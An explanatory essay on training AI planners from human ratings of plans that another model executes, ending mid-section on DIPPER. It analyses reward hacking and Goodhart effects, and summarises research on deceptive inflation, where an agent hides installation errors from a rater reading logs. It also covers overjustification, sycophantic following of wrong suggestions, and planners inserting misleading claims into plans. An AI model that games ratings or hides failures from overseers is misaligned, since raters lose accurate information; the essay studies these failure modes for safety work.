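# Human feedback on plans that another model will carry out

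## How planning and execution are divided, and where the rater stands

Many AI systems split a job between two learned models. The planner writes a plan, such as a list of steps or a set of subgoals, and the executor tries to carry it out. Web agents, coding agents and household robots can all be built this way. Developers can use human feedback to improve the planner. An easy way to collect it is to show a person, the rater, two plans for the same job and ask which they prefer. Neither plan has to be run, so the rater judges only the text, and training then moves the planner towards the kind of text that raters prefer.

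A plan can read well and still be too hard for the executor to carry out, so ratings based on the plan alone might steer a planner towards plans that fail. They might also do no harm, for instance when the executor is so capable that any sensible plan succeeds. Where the ratings do mislead the planner, showing raters what happened when the plan ran might help, but outcomes are noisy too, and experiments would need to test whether people judge plans better when they see the outcomes.

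Someone might ask a kitchen robot to clean up juice spilled on the counter, and the planner might offer two plans. Plan A is to open the drawer, take out a clean cloth, wipe the counter and drop the cloth in the laundry basket. Plan B is to pick up the sponge beside the sink, wipe the counter and put the sponge back. A rater who reads both will probably choose A because a fresh cloth is more hygienic. But if this robot usually fails to open drawers, the rater can't tell that from the text of plan A. A rater can face the same choice with a coding agent when one plan restructures a whole module, the other patches a single function, and the model that writes the code is far more reliable at patching.

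### What each of them has to go on

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe a planner that turns the user's objective into a structured plan, anything from a numbered list to a graph of dependent steps. The executor carries out the steps one at a time and calls the tools each one needs. It can be a smaller and cheaper language model, a full agent, or plain code with no learned components. Plans for learned executors are the hardest to rate, because nobody can tell from a specification what those executors will be able to do.

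The executor usually works from more information than the planner had. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), the executor is Qwen3-8B, a small language model not trained for the task. At every call it receives the goal, the current observation, the complete plan, the history of the run and the grammar of permitted actions, and it returns a single action. In the kitchen example, the planner has the request and perhaps a description of the room, the executor has the plan and a camera image of the drawer handle, and the rater has the request and the two plans.

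Under the guidelines in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), annotators read a researcher's goal and two AI-written research plans, then say which plan they prefer without anyone having carried out either one.

A rater differs from a verifier, Del Rosario and colleagues' term for the human expert or model that approves an agent's plan before it runs. A verifier's refusal stops only the plan under review, while a rater's preference changes the planner and so affects every later plan.

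### Planning once, or again after each step

Some planners write the whole plan at the start, while others revisit it whenever new information comes in. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the main alternative to planning up front, in which the model thinks, takes one action, reads the result and thinks again. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) point out that a planner that replans after a failure and one that plans step by step can use the same record of actions and observations, but consult it at different times. On question answering over databases and Wikipedia, planning once and replanning only on failure matched the accuracy of step-by-step planning with two to three times fewer tokens. A failed lookup does little harm in those tasks, but replanning can't undo some physical failures, such as a robot dropping a glass.

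Frequent replanning seems to help on web tasks. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of one language model as planner and executor. Given the request to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project, the planner writes "navigate to the Contributors section" and then "identify and follow the top contributor", and the executor reads the page's HTML and turns each step into clicks. With a fixed plan, the pair completed 43.63 percent of the 165 web tasks in WebArena-Lite. With a new plan after every step, they completed 53.94 percent, but that version also had extra training data, so replanning may not account for the whole gain. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that the right amount of replanning depends mostly on how unpredictable the environment is.

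Replanning matters to the rater because it changes how much harm an unworkable first plan does. If the drawer sticks, a planner that can switch to the sponge loses only a minute, but an executor that must follow plan A to the end leaves the counter sticky.

Executors also depart from plans without being told to. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had language models declare a plan and then gave it to a generic ReAct-style executor running on the same model. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the executor carried out the declared steps in order in only 21.5 to 27.4 percent of runs, depending on the model, and the share fell as plans grew longer. Executors built to enforce the plan's structure raised task success there from 0.48 to 0.92. Some of that gain has little to do with following the plan more closely, since the best-performing design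 tried several plans and kept the most promising run. Still, an executor often won't follow the plan that a rater has approved.

The planner still matters. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, put stronger and weaker language models into the two roles on 84 banking, chat, travel and office tasks, and found that a weak planner hurt performance more than a weak executor did. A bad plan can be worse than none. Erdogan and colleagues' trained executor reached 36.97 percent without a planner but only 23.63 percent with an untrained one. The untrained planner's plans did not fit the websites, and Erdogan and colleagues think they confused the executor. Feedback on plans is therefore worth having, as long as it reflects what the executor can use.

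### Upper and lower policies

The same split is much older in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent's policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. In the hierarchical version, an upper policy sets a subgoal, such as "be at the drawer", and a lower policy chooses the motor commands to reach it. Chen and colleagues trace planner-executor systems back to feudal reinforcement learning and options, both from this field. In feudal reinforcement learning, a manager assigns subgoals to workers. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines an option as an extended action with its own policy, a set of situations in which it may start and a condition for stopping.

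*HiPER* (2026) applies the scheme to language agents. The agent keeps one subgoal across several turns, decides when to switch to another, and picks individual actions in between. A single model both plans and executes, so there is no separate executor whose limits a planner could misjudge. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) uses two models and trains them in turn. The executor first learns to follow the planner's plans, then its parameters stay fixed while the planner learns. This frozen executor gives the planner a stable target, but it can't learn to carry out a plan that is currently too hard for it.

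A weak lower level also distorts what the upper level learns from results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the lower controller cannot reliably reach a subgoal, the upper policy may learn "strange compensating behavior", and recommends testing the lower skills on their own before concluding that the upper policy is at fault. In the kitchen, a planner trained on results might learn to avoid drawers because the gripper is bad at opening them. That would be sensible until the gripper was repaired, when the planner would have no reason to keep avoiding them.

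### From a preference to a trained planner

Preference training turns people's choices into a score and then trains a model to earn a high score. Zhang and colleagues set out the recipe that Paul Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. A person sees two items and picks one. A neural network, the reward model, gives each item a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they reproduce people's choices under the formula

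$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

In the original, *r* is a sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour, but for a written plan it can be one number for the whole text. If eight raters in ten choose plan A over plan B, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.4. The reward model can then score plans that no person has read. In the last stage, the planner writes many plans, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the planner more likely to write the kinds that score highly. If the score comes from the text alone, the robot arm does not carry out any plans during this stage.

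Christiano and colleagues' raters watched clips, one or two seconds long, of the agent acting, so they could have seen a fumbled grasp. Zhang and colleagues say that one advantage of comparing stretches of behaviour is that the trainer can evaluate outcomes directly. The same mathematics can be applied to plans that nobody has run, but the raters then have no outcomes to observe.

People can also rate either the outcome, by judging once after the run whether the counter is clean, or each step of the plan separately. An outcome rating is an execution-grounded signal, meaning that it depends on what happened when an executor attempted the plan. If the counter is still dirty, though, the rating doesn't show whether the plan or the arm was at fault. If the counter is clean, the plan may still have been poor, because, as *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) observes, a capable executor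 can finish the task despite a poor plan and so earn the plan a high reward. Chen and colleagues find that such all-or-nothing signals are less informative to a learner as tasks get longer, which is why researchers have turned to step-level ones. Step ratings locate the fault more precisely. But if the rater only reads the steps, the ratings are again judgements of text, and the worth of a step depends on which executor has to continue from it.

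### Three senses of "feasible"

People call a plan feasible in more than one sense, as the robot system SayCan illustrates. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), a language model proposes steps and a robot carries them out using a library of learned skills. Asked about a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner. If the building has none, no agent there could follow the plan, so it is impossible in principle. Asked how a robot would bring an apple, a model may suggest buying one at a nearby shop. Somebody could do that, but the robot has no skill for it, so the plan is impossible with the available actions.

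The third sense is the probability of success. Ahn and colleagues estimate how likely each skill is to succeed from the current state, which they gloss as "if I ask the robot to do [it], will it do it?" Their experiment with drawers shows how much this sense can differ from the other two. Over 21 requests that involved a drawer, the system always chose a correct sequence of steps from skills the robot had, but it completed only 33 percent of the requests, even though it had weighed candidate steps by their estimated chance of success. The sample is small, but the gap between planning and execution is large.

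From here on, feasibility means the probability that this particular executor realises this particular plan in the given situation. Checking steps one by one can misjudge feasibility because it depends on the plan as a whole. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot picking up an object, where the angle of its grip may determine what it can do with the object afterwards. They also note that a planner doesn't fully control how a language-model agent carries out a step, and that some abstract plans have no workable detailed version.

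### What question is the rater answering?

A rater asked "Which plan do you prefer?" may judge whether the plan aims at something good, such as a hygienic counter or a tidy kitchen. Or the rater may accept the aim and judge whether the steps would achieve it if someone carried them out. Plan A passes both tests. A third question is whether the plan will work here, with this gripper and this drawer, and the rater is least likely to know the answer to that one. Feasibility-blind approval is approval given without evidence about whether the plan will work in its actual setting.

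SayCan separates the second and third questions. For each candidate skill, it multiplies the language model's probability that the skill is a right next step for the instruction by a learned estimate of the probability that the skill will succeed. Assuming a failed skill achieves nothing, the product is the probability that the skill makes progress on the instruction. Ahn and colleagues divided the human judging in the same way. Three raters judged whether a plan could achieve the instruction, regardless of execution, and three raters watched the robot and judged whether it had done the task.

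A single preference between two plans has no such division, so the training method has to assume one interpretation of it. Earlier work on human feedback had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues contrast TAMER, which treats a trainer's feedback on an action as its value under the trainer's ideal policy, with COACH, which treats it as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. In tests with synthetic feedback, whether such algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind they assumed. A rater who pictures someone competent opening the drawer is giving TAMER's kind of feedback. The system's owner, however, wants to know the plan's executor-relative value, which is the expected worth of what happens when this executor attempts it, failures included. A misranking occurs when the plan with the higher approval has the lower executor-relative value.

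Few studies have people rate plans, train the planner on those ratings, and then have a separate learned executor carry out the plans. *MENTOR* (2024) comes closest. It uses human preferences to guide an upper policy's choice of subgoals, while a lower policy learns to reach them and a separate constraint controls their difficulty. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a planner against a frozen executor. Part of the reward comes from a scorer that has no access to results, but that scorer learned from labels given by a language model standing in for human raters. Ahn and colleagues had people rate the plans and a learned executor run them, but used the plan ratings only to evaluate the system.

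## When approval and real value part company: a calculation

Two numbers for each plan are enough to work out when a misranking happens. Let *v* be what a plan is worth if the executor realises it, and let *f* be its feasibility. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the executor-relative value of plan *p* is

$$V(p) = f(p)\,v(p)$$

A blind rater may judge *v* perfectly from the text and still know nothing about *f*. This rater puts *p* above *q* whenever *v*(*p*) is larger than *v*(*q*). The order is wrong if *V*(*p*) is nevertheless smaller than *V*(*q*), which happens when

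$$\frac{f(q)}{f(p)} > \frac{v(p)}{v(q)}$$

The less attractive plan has more real value only if its advantage in reliability is proportionally larger than the other plan's advantage in attractiveness. Suppose wiping the counter with a clean cloth is worth 10, wiping it with the sponge is worth 8, and the robot completes the sponge plan 90 percent of the time, which gives that plan a value of 7.2. If the robot completes the cloth plan 80 percent of the time, that plan's value is 8 and the rater is right to prefer it. If the drawer sticks so often that the robot completes the cloth plan only 60 percent of the time, its value drops to 6 and the same preference is a misranking. The two plans have equal value when the robot completes the cloth plan 72 percent of the time.

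To correct the ranking, raters need to know which plans this robot is bad at. Knowing its average success rate wouldn't help. If the robot completes 75 percent of its jobs and raters know nothing else about it, they can only multiply every plan's worth by 0.75, which leaves the order unchanged.

### Costly failures and long plans

Some failures leave things worse than before. If a failed attempt at plan *p* costs *c*(*p*), the value becomes

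$$V(p) = f(p)\,v(p) - \bigl(1 - f(p)\bigr)\,c(p)$$

Suppose a failed attempt at the cloth plan pulls the drawer off its rails, at a cost of 5, while a dropped sponge costs nothing. The cloth plan with 80 percent feasibility is now worth 8 minus 1, or 7, which is just below the sponge plan. Leaving the juice on the counter is now better than attempting a plan whose feasibility is below *c*/(*v* + *c*), which is one third for the cloth plan.

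When some failures are worse than others, even the robot's average success rate is useful. A rater who knows that the robot often fails can give more weight to how badly each plan might go wrong, which is sometimes clear from the plan's text. For example, carrying a full jug across the room could clearly end worse than wiping around it.

Feasibility also falls with length. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the executor can't recover from a failed step, then a 5-step plan succeeds 77 percent of the time and a 12-step plan 54 percent. The longer plan must be worth at least 1.43 times as much as the shorter one to deserve the higher rating. Seven extra steps that mostly make the plan look thorough are unlikely to add that much value. The required ratio falls to about 1.07 if each step is 99 percent reliable, and rises to nearly five if each is 80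 percent reliable. Blind ratings of long plans are therefore much safer for a good executor than for a mediocre one. Real steps are rarely independent, though. A gripper that has opened the drawer once can probably open it again, and an executor that retries or asks for a new plan will do better than these figures.

### What training on approval does

Preference training shifts a planner's probabilities over all the plans it can write, so a few misrankings don't necessarily make the planner worse. To see the overall effect, assume that raters' choices follow the preference formula with *v* as the score. With enough comparisons, the reward model then recovers *v* up to a constant.

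Training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain, the exact solution multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the score. If the untrained planner writes plan *p* with probability π₀(*p*), the trained one writes it with probability

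$$\pi_h(p) = \frac{\pi_0(p)\,e^{h\,v(p)}}{\sum_q \pi_0(q)\,e^{h\,v(q)}}$$

*h* is the strength of optimisation. At *h* = 0 the planner is unchanged, and as *h* grows the planner concentrates on the plans that raters like best. Adding a constant to every score has no effect because the constant cancels. Real training only approximates this distribution, because for a language model the sum in the denominator runs over every text the model could write.

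Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to *h* gives

$$\frac{d}{dh}\log \pi_h(p) = v(p) - \mathbb{E}_h[v]$$

where the last term is the average approval of the planner's current plans. A plan gains probability if it scores above that average and loses probability if it scores below. Multiplying by π_h(*p*)*V*(*p*) and summing over all plans gives the effect on what the user actually gets:

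$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[V] = \mathbb{E}_h[vV] - \mathbb{E}_h[v]\,\mathbb{E}_h[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_h(v, V)$$

More training therefore does harm exactly when approval and executor-relative value covary negatively across the plans the planner now writes. Replacing *V* with *v* gives the rate of change of mean approval, which is the variance of *v* and can never be negative. Mean approval therefore keeps rising whether the plans are getting better or worse. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) states both results for tilted distributions in general.

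If the executor is equally reliable on every plan, with feasibility *f*, the covariance is *f* times the variance of *v*. In this case, training on blind approval never makes the planner worse, however intense the training and even if the executor fails most of the time.

The covariance also connects back to misrankings. If *p* and *q* are two plans drawn independently from the current planner, then

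$$\mathrm{Cov}_h(v, V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v(p) - v(q))\,(V(p) - V(q))\bigr]$$

Each correctly ranked pair adds to this average and each misranked pair subtracts from it. A misranked pair subtracts more when its two plans differ widely in approval and in value, and when the planner often writes both. The share of pairs that raters rank correctly is therefore a poor guide to whether training will help.

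The exponential formula is an idealisation, but a covariance also determines the change under other kinds of training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that when any training step changes a model's output probabilities, the average of a fixed property of those outputs changes by the covariance between that property and the factor by which each output's probability was multiplied. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

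Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic where each question came with a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, some training runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. The covariances, added up over training, matched the measured change to within 0.016. A planner's plans could become longer or more ambitious in the same way if those qualities tend to accompany approval. Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, but it can't forecast a whole training run without further assumptions.

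### Three plans

A small example with hypothetical numbers shows how approval can help at first and then do harm. A planner is equally likely to write any of three plans. The first is poor but easy, with *v* = 2 and *f* = 0.9. The second is good and just as easy, with *v* = 7 and *f* = 0.9. The third is the most impressive but usually fails, with *v* = 10 and *f* = 0.3. Their executor-relative values are 1.8, 6.3 and 3.0, so the second plan is best for this executor, but blind raters prefer the third.

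| Optimisation strength *h* | Share of third plan | Mean approval | Expected *V* | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 6.3 | 3.70 | +2.47 |
| 0.15 | 52% | 7.8 | 3.90 | +0.24 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 8.7 | 3.82 | −1.04 |
| 1 | 95% | 9.9 | 3.16 | −0.44 |

Early training mostly removes the first plan, which raters correctly judge to be poor. Once that plan is rare, training mainly replaces the second plan with the third, which raters wrongly prefer. Expected value peaks at an *h* of about 0.17 and falls back to its starting level by about 0.4. Meanwhile, mean approval climbs from 6.3 towards 10, so a developer who watched only approval would see steady progress.

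Choosing plans by rating has the same effect without any training. If the planner writes two plans and the robot runs the better-rated one, expected value rises from 3.70 to 3.97. If the planner writes four, expected value falls to 3.60, because the four usually include the third plan, which always gets the highest rating.

Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. For one selection method they study, which samples several outputs and favours the higher-scoring ones, it is the point where the covariance between true reward and proxy score reaches zero. They also describe three patterns in which true reward doesn't rise and then fall. It can improve throughout, as it does when the plans are equally feasible. It can decline from the start, as it would if the planner only ever wrote the second and third plans. It can also fall first and recover later, which could happen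 if the top-rated plan really was the best for its executor but the planner seldom wrote it before training.

Finding the threshold requires some true scores. For a planner, this means running a sample of its current plans on the executor and checking whether the higher-rated ones also do better. A check made before training is not enough, because the covariance changes as the planner does, and in the example it starts well above zero.

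### Goodhart's law

The rise and fall is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes misspecification from reward hacking, both of which the law can cover. A score is misspecified if it ranks some outputs in the wrong order, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the score makes the real result worse. The three-plan planner's score is misspecified from the beginning, but reward hacking starts only at the peak.

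Rise-and-fall curves also appear in experiments with language models. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true reward first grows like the square root of the KL divergence and eventually declines. Aouad and colleagues ask how the number of human comparisons changes this. In their model the achievable gain grows like

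$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the amount of KL divergence that training allows. They tested the dependence on *M* with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, and the formula fitted well.

That result gives developers a reason to collect more comparisons before training harder, but more comparisons don't fix the problem with blind approval. The annotators in that model prefer the truly better response, apart from random noise, so more data brings the learned score closer to the truth. When raters judge plans blind, more data only brings the reward model closer to *v*, which is the wrong target. In the three-plan example, the reward model already matches *v* exactly.

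Optimisation can also fail through extreme scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if very large errors in the reward are common enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. When large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured seemed to be of this safer kind. Their analysis concerns rewards and usefulness that can grow without limit, but the three-plan example goes wrong even with a ceiling of 10, because the plan that raters overestimate most is also the one they like best.

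Errors at the top of the scale matter so much because optimisation selects for high scores. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, the score agreed with true reward on all but the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses. That mismatch was enough for a method that relied less on the score to earn about 10 percent more true reward than picking the highest-scoring response, once there were around 50 responses to choose from. Similarly, a few ambitious plans that raters love but the executor can't carry out could matter more than many mistakes about ordinary plans.

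Other errors hardly matter, and some even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, the usual way to train a model on a reward. These methods adjust the probability of common outputs faster than that of rare ones, so a model can get stuck for a long time on a mediocre output that it already writes often. Scoring that output too low can then speed up learning. Errors on outputs that the model almost never writes make little difference. These results rest on a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. However, Shang and colleagues also found that ranking measures that account for the harm of each error usually predict a trained language model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy does. Two raters who make equally many mistakes can therefore produce different planners, depending on what the planner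 wrote at the start, which the exponential formula leaves out.

Keeping the trained planner close to the starting one gives some protection. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower bound on how much true reward improves when the score correlates with true reward under the starting policy and training avoids behaviour that policy rarely shows. In its traffic simulation example, the trained policy learned to stop cars indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. For a planner, this favours stopping training early and distrusting any plan that scores far above those the starting planner wrote.

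Rating outcomes instead of plans would remove the error that comes from ignoring *f*, but Goodhart's law would still apply. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed, slightly wrong score for outcomes. Under their conditions, such an agent does worse than one that acts at random, while an agent of limited ability still produces something valuable. The danger in their case comes from great competence, whereas a planner trained on the text of its plans mostly risks failing because it never learns what its executor can do.

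### When the executor changes

Suppose engineers improve the robot and the third plan's feasibility rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Its value is now 8.0, above the second plan's 6.3, so the unchanged blind ratings put all three plans in the right order. Any feasibility above 0.63 would have produced the same order. Training on approval up to *h* = 1 now raises expected value from 5.37 to 7.92.

An execution-grounded signal measures how well plans work with one particular executor, so the labels people collected by running plans on the old robot are now out of date. In those labels, the second plan still ranks first and the third has a value of only 3.0. Training on them to the same strength produces a planner that writes the second plan 95 percent of the time and has an expected value of 6.31, which is better than no training but worse than following the blind raters.

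The Price equation covers this case with a second term. The first term measures the effect of changes in the planner's probabilities while holding each plan's value fixed, and the second adds the average change in those values. Freezing the executor keeps the second term at zero during training, but the term becomes nonzero when someone repairs the gripper or installs a better executor.

If developers store people's judgements of *v* separately from measured success rates, each upgrade takes less work because they can reuse the judgements and measure only *f* again. SayCan similarly multiplies a relevance score by a separate success estimate, although its relevance score came from a language model, not from raters.

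### Raters who see only part of what happened

The calculation so far assumes a rater who ignores the risk of failure, but most people have some idea of what might go wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training does when feedback depends on such beliefs. In its setup, raters judge an agent after it has acted but see only part of what it did.

In their set-up, a run of the agent is a sequence of states *s* with a total worth *G*(*s*). The rater sees an observation *o*(*s*), such as a log file, and forms a belief *B*, which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind it. The rater then compares two observations by their expected worth under that belief, following the same preference formula as before. The standard training method assumes that the rater saw everything, so with unlimited data it credits each run with

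$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\bigl(s' \mid o(s)\bigr)\,G(s')$$

and trains the agent to maximise how good its runs look. If this number is larger than *G*(*s*), the rater overestimates the run, and if it is smaller, the rater underestimates it.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the agent with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than the best policy does, and raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, raters underestimate the agent less, but the agent has given up real performance to achieve that. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, so the adviser is well informed but there is no time to discuss what to do next.

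They prove that if the observation is a fixed function of the run, and training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, at least one of the two failures must occur. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the difference between apparent and true value must be greater for the trained policy. That can happen only if its average overestimate is larger than the best policy's or its average underestimate is smaller.

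In the paper's main examples, an agent installs software in a terminal and a simulated rater reads the log. In the first, the agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. It can install CUDA normally, skip it, or install it with a command that hides error messages. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide errors.

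In the second example, installing the NumPy library normally produces no message if it succeeds. The agent can add a flag that prints a long report, which the rater would rather not read. A rater who doubts that silence means success teaches the agent to print the report anyway, which is overjustification, while a rater who assumes success too readily teaches it to skip the installation. Lang and colleagues calculated the levels of rater belief at which the agent's behaviour should switch, and the trained agents matched the prediction in every setting of the first example and all but four of the second.

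Lang and colleagues show that training that accounts for the rater's beliefs may still leave some of the rater's values undetermined, even when those beliefs are known perfectly. Ratings can't distinguish between two accounts of what the rater wants if both give every observation the same expected value. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent tried to hide errors. The ratings therefore reveal only an average over the two cases, and they are consistent with a rater who values hidden errors highly. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity.

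In four small tests, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity also remained in that test. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake about the rater's values.

### From part of a run to none of it

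Rating a plan before anyone runs it is an extreme case of this framework. The run consists of the plan and everything the executor then does, but the rater observes only the plan. That observation is still a fixed function of the run, as the framework requires, because the plan's text is part of the run. If the rater believes that plan *p* will succeed with probability *b*(*p*), and failure is worth nothing, approval equals *b*(*p*)*v*(*p*). The blind rater from the start of the calculation uses the same *b* for every plan, such as 1.

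If a rater assumes that the plan will succeed, the theorem leaves inflation as the only way training can go wrong. Such a rater never underestimates a run, because no run is worth more than one in which the plan succeeds, so overjustification is impossible. With a more doubtful rater, overjustification becomes possible again. For example, if raters distrust short plans, the planner may learn to add checks and reassurances that slow the executor down without making it more reliable.

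Lang and colleagues' assumption that the agent sees the full state of its environment fits less well here. Such an agent can learn to hide a particular error when one occurs, but a planner often knows no more about the drawer than the rater does. The planner can still drift towards overrated plans, because training rewards approval whether or not the planner knows why a plan is overrated, but the word "deceptive" overstates what is happening.

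Rating plans may be worse in another respect than the case they analyse. They assume that observations depend only on the environment, and they set aside agents that tell raters how things turned out. But the planner writes the plan and can include a line such as "the drawer opens easily". If raters believe it, *b* goes up and *f* stays the same.

Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment. That rater gives correct feedback on average without observing anything. The equivalent for plans is a rater who knows how often this executor completes each kind of plan. Giving raters a table of success rates could therefore work as well as showing them how the plan turned out, if they used the table properly.

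Modelling the rater's beliefs can recover only part of what a planner needs. Suppose developers know *b* and raters compare each plan with leaving the job undone, which fixes the zero point. A rater who approves the cloth plan at 9 and thinks it 90 percent likely to succeed must value its success at 10. If tests show that the robot completes the plan 60 percent of the time, the plan's executor-relative value is 6. Developers can calculate the 10 from the rating and *b*, but they need data on the executor to get the 60 percent. If the rater thinks a plan is impossible, approval is zero whatever success would be worth, so developers can't infer *v* from the rating.

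In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs this precisely. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that people don't hold probabilities over whole sequences of events and are more likely to think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. In an early experiment they describe, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Developers who know about this mistake can credit the praise to grasping, since that is what the evaluator thought was happening.

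Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate all the features that matter. They also show that a belief model can be inexact if it can represent everything the true one could, and they suggest building such models from large pretrained AI models. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiments with human raters. For plans, the relevant features might be "the counter ends up clean" and "the robot gets the drawer open". A belief model could help separate a rater's wish for a clean counter from an unfounded assumption that the robot will get the drawer open.

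## Simulated control and robots: subgoals the lower level cannot reach

When both levels of a system train at the same time, a plan's feasibility changes while the planner is still learning. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning had this problem before language models wrote plans, and have studied it mostly with simulated arms and mazes. Their plans are subgoals, usually positions to reach, and most of their raters are short scripts.

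### Why the upper policy's target moves

Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) describe the usual arrangement in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*. In their maze task, the upper policy picks a new subgoal every 15 time steps, and the lower policy has that long to reach it. The lower policy earns a reward when it comes close enough to the subgoal. The upper policy earns a reward for progress towards the final goal, and that progress depends on where the lower policy takes the arm.

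Early in training, a robot arm might reach a drawer handle in 20 percent of attempts. If reaching it earns a reward of 10, choosing the handle as a subgoal earns 2 on average. Later the arm succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the same subgoal from the same position earns 9 on average. An upper policy that learned early on to avoid the handle now has to unlearn that.

Stored experience slows the upper policy's unlearning. Many methods save past steps in a replay buffer and keep training on them. An old record may show that the upper policy set the handle as the subgoal, the arm stopped ten centimetres short and no reward followed. The upper policy keeps learning from that record long after the arm can reach the handle. Singh and colleagues call this problem non-stationarity.

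The lower policy depends on the upper one too, because it practises only the subgoals it receives. If they are all out of reach, it earns no reward and learns little, so the subgoals stay out of reach.

### Testing subgoals and rewriting old records

Hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), which Andrew Levy and colleagues published in 2019, trains the upper policy as if the lower one were already perfect. Suppose the upper policy sets the drawer's handle as the subgoal, but the arm ends up at the drawer's edge. HAC stores the step as if the edge had been the subgoal. The arm therefore reaches the subgoal in every stored step, and the stored steps remain valid training data as the lower policy improves.

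This alone would never teach the upper policy that some subgoals fail. HAC therefore tests a random share of the subgoals. In a test, the lower policy pursues the subgoal with its current skill, without exploratory moves. If it misses, the upper policy is penalized for proposing that subgoal.

HIRO, which Ofir Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, also rewrites old records, but chooses the new subgoal differently. It considers the original subgoal, the position the arm reached and several positions nearby, and keeps the one that would make the current lower policy most likely to repeat the recorded movements. Suppose the arm stopped ten centimetres short of its original subgoal. If the current policy would repeat those movements only when given the stopping point as its subgoal, HIRO records that point as the new subgoal.

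Levy and Nachum didn't design these methods for human ratings, and rewriting records could attach a rating to the wrong subgoal. If a rater approved of going to the handle, that approval doesn't cover going to the edge of the drawer. Developers would have to score the new subgoal with a reward model or store the ratings separately. Testing is easier to combine with ratings because it only adds a penalty and doesn't change the approved subgoal.

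Another remedy is to limit how far away a subgoal may be, since nearby positions are usually easier to reach. Distance is hard to measure, though, because a point just behind a wall may be close in a straight line but take a long time to reach.

### DIPPER: preferences with a feasibility penalty

Singh and colleagues' method, DIPPER, trains the upper policy on preferences and penalises subgoals that the lower policy handles badly. They pose this as one optimisation problem inside another, in which the upper policy should choose the best subgoals assuming that the lower policy responds to them optimally. Finding the best lower policy again after every change would take too long, so they turn the assumption into the penalty.

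Let *V*ᴸ(*s*, *g*) be the reward that the current lower policy can expect when it pursues subgoal *g* from state *s*, and let *V*ᴸ\*(*s*, *g*) be the most that any lower policy could expect. The difference between them is the lower policy's shortfall,

$$D(s,g) = V^L_*(s,g) - V^L(s,g)$$

The upper policy then maximises

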